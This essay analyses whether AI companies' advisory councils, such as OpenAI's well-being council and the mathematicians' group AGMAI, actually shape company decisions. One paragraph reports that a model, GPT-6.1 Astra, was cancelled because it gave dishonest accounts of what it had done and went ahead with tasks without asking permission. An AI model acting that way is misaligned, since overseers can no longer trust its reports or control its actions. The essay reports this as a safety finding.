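On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the members of its new council, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Altman had not warned OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The council is therefore unlikely to have reviewed the announcement as a group. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* that Altman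 had defended the plan against immediate criticism.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, and all the members objected. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member cited users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder mentions a unanimous vote in one place and unanimous pushback in another, so the council may not have held a formal vote.

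OpenAI's first response was to carry on. It had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in December, then delayed it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date, but said adult mode was still coming. It said that it wanted to focus on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. Later that month it confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was on hold indefinitely.

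By then OpenAI had plenty of reasons to stop. Its age-estimation software had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could let 12 million of them through. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its error rate was normal for the industry, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. That may be true, but a normal error rate could still give millions of children access to erotica.

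Training the model was also harder than expected. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

Some staff opposed the plan too. One senior employee left over it and told the Financial Times that AI shouldn't replace friends or family. TechRadar reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, also left soon after raising concerns, but that OpenAI says the departure was unrelated to those concerns.

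Investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that this objection may have been decisive. This is the outlet's inference, but it fits OpenAI's other decisions that week to shut down its video app Sora and scale back shopping within ChatGPT. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), the law scholar Gus Hurwitz called the retreat from erotica "a pure business decision" and compared it to the closure of Sora. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed instead to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

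The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI gave for waiting. It said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about erotic chats and that it wanted to do long-term research on their effects and on users' attachment to AI. The council had warned of similar problems in January. But OpenAI's employees had also raised similar worries, including compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, so the reason could have come from them instead.

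The council's objection may also have carried more weight once it was public. The Wall Street Journal reported it in mid-March, after the second postponement and before OpenAI confirmed the indefinite hold. OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. If it had then launched the feature and a user had come to harm, the family's lawyers would have quoted the warning from OpenAI's own experts. The leak came too late to have caused the early March postponement, but it may have made the feature harder to revive.

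OpenAI would probably have delayed adult mode even if the council had said nothing. The age checks and the model's training needed more work, and the company was also dropping other consumer products. The council may have lengthened the delay. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content.

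OpenAI has since cancelled a bigger product, a model called GPT-6.1 Astra planned for release in October 2026, because of its own test results. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. Outside advisers may also have influenced that decision, but the test results are enough to explain it. The same could be true of adult mode, which also did badly in OpenAI's own tests.

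### Parental controls and other protections for teenagers

OpenAI says individual experts among its advisers helped it choose which of ChatGPT's parental controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager may be in distress. It also says their feedback made the tone of the messages more caring and respectful.

These claims are believable, partly because they are modest. The psychologists who later joined the council know a lot about how families react to such messages, and wording is easy to change. But OpenAI hasn't published the earlier drafts or the original order of priorities, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the experts made.

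This help also came before the council first met in October. OpenAI released parental tools in September 2025, including one that lets parents block access at set times (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). There is also no evidence that the experts persuaded OpenAI to have parental controls in the first place. The Raine family had sued the company in August, giving it a strong reason to offer them.

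Age prediction is a weaker case. When OpenAI introduced the council, it did not mention age prediction among the experts' contributions. The company had announced the technology before Altman announced adult mode, and Engadget links its introduction to lawsuits from families. The council's later warning that minors would get around the checks could have encouraged OpenAI to improve them, but this is only a guess.

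With later protections, the difficulty is that OpenAI consults so many experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which came out 13 days after the company introduced the council, describes work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the resulting changes cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. A few council members may have contributed, but given the timing and the number of other experts, it is unreasonable to give the council much credit.

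In December 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) calls these principles "informed by expert guidance". That guidance could have come from the council, the Global Physician Network or someone else.

Eight months later, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes it as building on the parental controls, the principles and age prediction. This version must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, which fits the council's worry about emotional dependence. However, many parents and researchers shared that worry, and OpenAI was facing what ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) called "a string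 of lawsuits" over harm to young people. Showing that the council was behind any of these changes would require a more specific match, such as an unusual feature that a council member had proposed.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department excluded the company from military contracts. A council of former defence and intelligence officials could have given useful advice on this kind of dispute.

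It is unclear whether Anthropic asked the council for advice on the dispute. The members could have encouraged the company to hold firm, urged it to compromise or stayed out, and outsiders would have seen the same result. Public silence from the council would therefore not show whether it had influence.

The council is somewhat less likely to have played a large role because Anthropic was defending an existing position. The company restricted the use of Claude for weapons and surveillance before the council existed, and chief executive Dario Amodei said during the dispute that its contracts with the department had never included the two uses. Advisers can still persuade a company not to give in, but that influence is even harder to detect than a change of plan.

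Richard Fontaine's influence as a council member would be particularly hard to assess. If Anthropic's executives listened to him on the Pentagon, they may have done so because he was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than because he was on the council.

### The other three councils

Most members of Meta's advisory group later took roles at the company, so the group has clearly affected who runs Meta. It is much less clear whether its advice changed a product or a strategy. Once Nat Friedman was helping to lead Meta's AI work, any influence he had was as an employee.

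To see whether Anthropic's economic council has had an effect, one would look for changes in the company's research. For example, if a member criticised how the Economic Index measured automation and Anthropic then changed the measure, the published reports would include both versions but not the member's advice. Anton Korinek's account of the council describes its tasks, which is not enough to identify such a change.

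OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council is the hardest to credit with changing any decision, because it is unclear whether OpenAI ever appointed its members. The council can't have prompted the company's programme to give trusted defenders stronger tools, since OpenAI announced both at the same time.

### Advice that anyone can check

The mathematicians' group, AGMAI, is a much easier case to assess. OpenAI was still working out how to release its new results when AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received over 600 replies. The group published its recommendations on 29 September 2026, and OpenAI released a broad range of results a week later. The table compares some recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) with what OpenAI described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

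| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that most mathematicians can't use | Continued the tests and defended them |
| Put the results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, but said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Published 10 summaries of reasoning and estimates of the computing power used |
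| As far as possible, write proofs in a form that a computer can check | Did this for many of the proofs and promised more |
| Disclose how many problems of similar difficulty the models failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Fund work to help people understand the results, and let independent nonprofits choose the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

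OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice, which is probably true, because a company promoting its model would have little reason to publish statistics on attempted problems unless someone asked for them. The computer-checked proofs are weaker evidence, because OpenAI might well have released them anyway to help convince people that its results are correct.

OpenAI was more willing to change how it released the results than how it did the research. AGMAI's most basic request was that the company stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI declined, saying such tests were important for developing tools that help scientists. One can disagree with that reply, but mathematicians at least know what OpenAI rejected and roughly why.

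The group's terms made this comparison possible. Hairer writes that its members signed nothing restricting what they say in public, apart from "obvious confidentiality requirements", and that nobody else takes part in their conversations. Axon's ethics board had also published its advice. Outsiders learned that the members of OpenAI's well-being council had objected to adult mode only when a newspaper reported it.

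### Why the visible cases can mislead

Journalists are more likely to hear about rejected advice than accepted advice, because advisers have more reason to talk to a reporter when the company ignores them.

Suppose a company accepts 80 of its council's 100 recommendations and rejects 20. If reporters learn about a quarter of the rejections but only one in 40 of the acceptances, the public will hear of five rejections and two acceptances. The company will seem to reject most of its council's advice, although it accepts most of it.

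Company announcements have the opposite bias. OpenAI had good reason to publicise the experts' help in making messages to parents kinder, but no reason to publicise their objection to erotica. Even together, the two kinds of source are unlikely to reveal a serious warning that the company rejected and nobody leaked.

Advice can also take effect long after the company seems to have ignored it. The New York Times article *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes one example. After a study that OpenAI did with a lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT remind people in very long sessions to take a break. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to push. OpenAI took up the idea months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.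 The reports made the problem urgent, but the researchers had already supplied a solution, so both deserve some of the credit. The council's warning about adult mode may likewise deserve some of the credit, but not all of it.

A council's influence is hardest to find when it happens before anyone asks for advice. For example, a product manager at OpenAI might drop an idea without consulting the well-being council because its members would clearly object.

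## Are the councils designed to influence decisions or to manage stakeholders?

OpenAI's well-being council seems designed both to influence decisions and to manage stakeholders. Its members can affect a product during development, but OpenAI decides when to consult them and usually what the public hears about their advice. Anthropic openly gave its national security council both purposes, advising the company and helping it form partnerships with government. Outsiders know too little about the terms of the other newer councils to say much about their purpose with confidence.

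Stakeholder management here means keeping the confidence of the people a company depends on, such as regulators, customers and staff, whether or not the company changes its decisions.

### Intentions, design and practice

People who argue about whether a council is "real" are often answering different questions. Some may be asking why the company created it, others what its terms allow, and others what it has done. The answers can differ for the same council.

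Mustafa Suleyman seems to have sincerely wanted criticism from DeepMind's health reviewers, but their terms still let the company close the panel. OpenAI's motives for creating its temporary Nonprofit Commission are more doubtful. Goldman suggested that the commission might be only partly about philanthropy, because OpenAI needed the California attorney general's approval to restructure and had to look committed to its nonprofit mission. But even if OpenAI set up the commission to reassure officials, it did more than give a friendly endorsement, since it later asked for continuing oversight by the attorneys general.

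A company's motives for creating a council are hard to establish, partly because it rarely has just one. A head of safety may want the council's knowledge, while a lawyer may want evidence that the company took care. Both can vote for the same council without agreeing on its purpose.

### Why one council can do both

A company that wanted a council only to reassure the public might still have to listen to it some of the time. Parents who hear that psychologists helped write ChatGPT's messages to families will be reassured only if they think the psychologists could have changed what the messages said. Many well-known researchers would also refuse to join a council whose advice the company plainly ignored, because they have reputations to protect.

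A company's response to advice that is hard to follow is better evidence of whether its council is meant to influence decisions or manage stakeholders. OpenAI can easily adopt kinder wording in a message to parents, and doing so makes the company look good. Giving up a product that the chief executive has already promised is much harder. When the well-being council objected to erotica in ChatGPT, OpenAI initially went ahead with its plan.

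### Theories that predict stakeholder management

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of how organisations absorb outsiders in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that built dams and supplied electricity in the rural South. The agency protected itself politically by bringing outsiders into its work, a practice Selznick called co-optation.

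In formal co-optation, outsiders get a public role and share responsibility for what the organisation does, but have little power over it. Selznick thought the TVA's local farmers' associations mostly fit this description. In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly gives real influence to people who could harm it. The TVA let agricultural colleges and their allies in the farm lobby shape its farm programme, and they defended the TVA in return. The TVA ended up working against other federal agencies that these groups disliked.

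Critics of advisory councils tend to remember only the farmers' associations from Selznick's account, which also implies that a council can have a lot of influence if its members could seriously hurt the company. WordDisk's *Co-opted* gives elite status, specialist knowledge and the ability to threaten an organisation's goals as the usual grounds for bringing in outsiders. OpenAI's psychologists have mainly specialist knowledge, and Anthropic's former senators have status as well. The leading mathematicians whom OpenAI approached in September 2026 had both, and could also threaten the company's goals because their profession was already protesting against it.

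OpenAI says it remains responsible for its decisions, so it has not tried to share the blame with its experts, at least on paper. This does not fit formal co-optation well.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the offices and procedures that people around them consider proper, because this brings support whether or not it improves the work. If a procedure would get in the way, the organisation keeps it but separates it from what staff do every day, and avoids checking too closely whether it achieves anything. On this view, a council could meet regularly and sincerely while the product teams carried on as before, even if nobody at the company had planned it that way.

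Lauren Edelman applied a related idea to the law in *Working Law* (2016). US civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and diversity offices. Judges came to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called such structures symbolic, though some did reduce discrimination, and courts risked giving the same credit to those that did not.

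If Edelman's account applied to OpenAI, we would expect courts and regulators to give the company credit simply for having a well-being council. Some evidence suggests otherwise, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware relied on the directors' Safety and Security Committee in their conditions for OpenAI's restructuring. They may have found the council encouraging, but they wanted something stronger. The lawsuits over users' deaths will be a better test. OpenAI could cite its work with experts as evidence of reasonable care, and a judge would then have to decide whether to examine what the experts changed.

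The most common criticism of companies' ethics boards is "ethics washing". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines it as using the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. The article also suggests that the flaws of corporate ethics may be "features rather than bugs", because a company that keeps people busy with technical dilemmas and the conduct of individual engineers leaves them less time to question its power and profits.

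Most of the newer councils don't use the language of ethics, so the label fits them only loosely, but the point about distraction fits better. OpenAI asked its well-being experts which guardrails ChatGPT needs, and a group can spend years on that without discussing whether a company should profit from lonely people's attachment to a chatbot. Still, the narrow task didn't stop the members from objecting to erotica altogether, rather than just suggesting better warnings.

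In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2022) accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but thinks its critics can make the mistake of trivialising ethics and moral philosophy, which Bietti calls "ethics bashing". Bietti argues that moral philosophy can help people compare different kinds of regulation instead of serving as an excuse for self-regulation. Similarly, a company may use a psychologist's name for publicity, but that doesn't affect whether the psychologist is right about teenagers.

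### The case for real influence

The simplest reason to convene a council is that outsiders know things the company doesn't. The mathematician Jerome Buzzi was sceptical of this in a comment on Hairer's essay about joining the mathematicians' group AGMAI, pointing out that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards. OpenAI already had mathematicians on its staff, and it could hire psychologists too.

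Still, outside advisers can offer things that employees can't easily provide. Someone who depends on OpenAI for a salary may hesitate to say that a project should stop, and a staff mathematician would have trouble finding out what the rest of the profession would accept. Buzzi's objection is a good reason to doubt that companies ever set up councils only because they lack knowledge, but the councils' advice could still be useful.

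Advisers can also pressure a company without having any legal power over it. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), a board can publish its advice and provoke an outcry, or its members can resign or threaten to. Employees might threaten to leave, which is serious for a company that struggles to find talent, and shareholders could get involved.

A resignation puts pressure on a company only if people notice it and know the reason. Alessandro Acquisti left Google's council with a public statement, and Axon's nine members explained their departure at length. But Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski disappeared from OpenAI's list of well-being council members without explanation, though the reasons may be mundane. A profile of Przybylski in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Capturing the Digital Footprints of Video Game Play* dates the council work to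 2025 and gives no reason for its end.

The threat of resignation is also hard to use twice. Axon announced a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council within months of losing most of its old ethics board. Schuett and colleagues write that the council gives feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". It had 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. The members who resigned had helped to stop a drone project, but Axon soon had a larger group of advisers whose task looks narrower.

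Much useful advice is given without any threat. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI described working closely with experts from the well-being council and its Global Physician Network on a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact. The company had not yet launched the feature, so it could still act on their advice. A veto would have added little if everyone wanted the feature and disagreed only about how it should work.

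Schuett and colleagues also think that senior people may win executives' trust and influence important decisions more easily, which is especially useful for a body that can only advise. They add that a company can use "celebrity" members for publicity. The former senators and intelligence officials on Anthropic's council could serve either purpose, so the fame of a council's members is poor evidence of what the company wants from them.

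### Six tests of a council's design

A council designed to influence decisions should differ in some visible ways from one designed only to reassure people. The six features below draw partly on the design choices that Schuett and colleagues discuss.

- Consultation before the decision. A company that wants advice should ask for it while it can still change its plans. If it mainly wants reassurance, it can ask afterwards, or only about details.
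- Access to unreleased products. This carries some risk for the company, because advisers may leak or object. A company has little reason to take that risk just for show, when a polished presentation would do.
- Independent appointment. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often choose the first members, and that a board is more independent if it then chooses its own successors. A company that wants reassurance would rather pick people unlikely to embarrass it.
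- A duty to answer. If the company has to reply to advice, it cannot quietly forget it.
- A right to publish. This is a weak test of influence, since companies have good reasons to keep frank advice private. It matters more for whether outsiders can tell what happened.
- Protection from dismissal. Schuett and colleagues would allow a member's removal only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never because of the member's substantive decisions. A company that only wants reassurance would keep the power to remove a critic.

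The table applies these tests to two earlier panels and three newer councils. "Unclear" means the known public record is not enough to tell whether a test is met, so it counts neither for nor against a council.

| Test | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Axon's ethics board | OpenAI's well-being council | Anthropic's national security council | Meta's advisory group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before the decision | Mostly reviewed existing work | Promised, but Axon broke the promise in 2022 | On some features | Unclear | Unclear |
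| Access to unreleased products | Broad access to systems | Yes, including an early drone plan | Some, through briefings and consultation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Independent appointment | No | No | No | No | No |
| Duty to answer | None known, but DeepMind answered both reports | None known, but Axon answered on face matching | None announced | Unclear | Unclear |
| Right to publish | Yes | Yes | None announced | Unclear | Unclear |
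| Protection from dismissal | No, DeepMind closed the panel | None known | None announced | Unclear | Unclear |

All five companies chose their own advisers. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon's board of directors appointed the ethics board's first members, and Suleyman picked DeepMind's reviewers. If company control over appointments were enough to make a council a public relations exercise, the best of the earlier panels would count as public relations exercises too.

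The clearest difference between the earlier boards and the recent councils is how much they published, but this comparison makes the earlier boards look better than they were. DeepMind's and Axon's panels are easy to assess because they published so much. Google's council, which never met, would have done worse than OpenAI's on several tests.

OpenAI's council does best on the tests most closely related to influence, because its members have seen some features before release. It does worse on the tests of whether its advice would still affect decisions in a serious disagreement. OpenAI can therefore use the experts' knowledge when it wants to, but it faces few formal obstacles to ignoring their advice.

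The table leaves out pay because a company could pay members whether it wanted their influence or only their names. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With two official meetings a year, a member who attended both would have earned $15,000, which is useful money but probably not enough to make a law professor dependent on Axon. The staff support that the board received from the Policing Project was better evidence that its work was meant to be serious, because a company that only wanted famous names would have had less reason to want research and detailed reports.

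Access to information also depends on the company's employees. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold or exaggerate information, or bury it in long documents, so board members may want good relationships with a few trusted employees. This may have become harder at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom the company fired in October 2026, wrote in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they worried their former safety colleagues were now afraid to speak openly and work as before. They addressed the letter to three bodies they considered responsible for safety oversight, including a Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and accused the three of breaking rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure of the rules are less likely to tell an outside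 psychologist that a safeguard isn't working.

### Does a lack of binding authority mean that a council is only public relations?

Almost every company keeps the final say, even companies that badly want advice. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board. They expected many companies to oppose giving a board that much power. They also note that even if a contract makes a board's decisions binding, the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores them is liability for breach of contract.

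A council's lack of a veto is weak evidence of what its company wants from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the companies with councils mainly want advice and half mainly want reassurance. If 95% of the companies that want advice and all of the others keep the final say, then once we learn that a council has no veto, the chance that its company mainly wants reassurance rises from 50% to about 51%.

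Early access to unreleased products could be much better evidence of what a company wants from its council than whether the council has a veto. Suppose that 80% of companies that mainly want advice give their councils this access, but only 40% of those that mainly want to reassure stakeholders do. If we first thought a company was equally likely to be either kind, learning that its council had early access would raise the chance that it mainly wants advice from 50% to 67%. The real percentages are unknown, and many companies want both advice and reassurance, but the lack of a veto is clearly a poor reason to dismiss a council.

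Critics make a stronger case when they say that a veto would matter in a serious conflict. Axon's promise to consult its board, for instance, did not delay the announcement of its Taser drone, but a binding right for the board to review new weapons might have.

### Do real experts mean real influence?

A company that wants its council only to reassure people still needs real experts, because nobody would be reassured by a panel of unknown people with no relevant training. So the quality of the members, which defenders of councils sometimes point to, doesn't show that a council is designed to influence decisions.

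Axon is the best case for separating expertise from influence, because the same board had very different results. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice on face matching, and in 2022 it announced a drone that most of the members had opposed. Some of the membership had changed, but there is no reason to think the board had become less expert. The difference was that Rick Smith, the chief executive, had his own doubts about face recognition but wanted the drone. The members' expertise probably helped when he was undecided, but it wasn't enough to stop the drone announcement once he had made up his mind.

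Expertise can matter more for small decisions. A product manager with no strong view about how to word an alert will probably accept a psychologist's suggestion. A council could have a lot of influence on decisions like this and almost none on whether the company launches a product.

### What companies and advisers say about their own role

The companies have not claimed much power for their councils. OpenAI says its experts' role is to "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy interactions with AI, and it doesn't suggest that they can stop anything. Anthropic said openly that it wanted help with partnerships.

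AGMAI, a group of mathematicians, differs from the five newer councils most in who chose its members. According to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some of the mathematicians, who then invited the others themselves. The Institute for Advanced Study provides the group's legal, technical and communications support. Melanie Matchett Wood, a member, told The Harvard Crimson that the goal was to work for "the best interests of mathematics" (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

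Hairer thought AI companies might ignore the group's advice, and that it would be "very naïve" to believe they wouldn't try to use its statements for publicity. He joined anyway because mathematicians had publicly demanded that AI companies behave better, and he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one of those companies asked how. Refusing would also have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out of touch.

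According to the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), part of what he feared soon happened. The day after OpenAI released its results and credited AGMAI's advice, AHM (2026) accused the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's central premise, that AI companies should stop testing advanced problems on internal models. It called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

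AHM is right that OpenAI rejected the request AGMAI had put first. The pattern also resembles what Meyer and Rowan described, since OpenAI changed how it presented its results but kept the underlying practice. But AHM goes too far in accusing OpenAI of "total disregard" for the norms of research. OpenAI followed some of the recommendations and gave a reason for continuing its tests. A company that took the advice seriously but disagreed with part of it might have done the same.

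Publishing the recommendations let AHM identify, within a day, the most important advice that OpenAI had turned down, but it did not stop the company from using the group's name.
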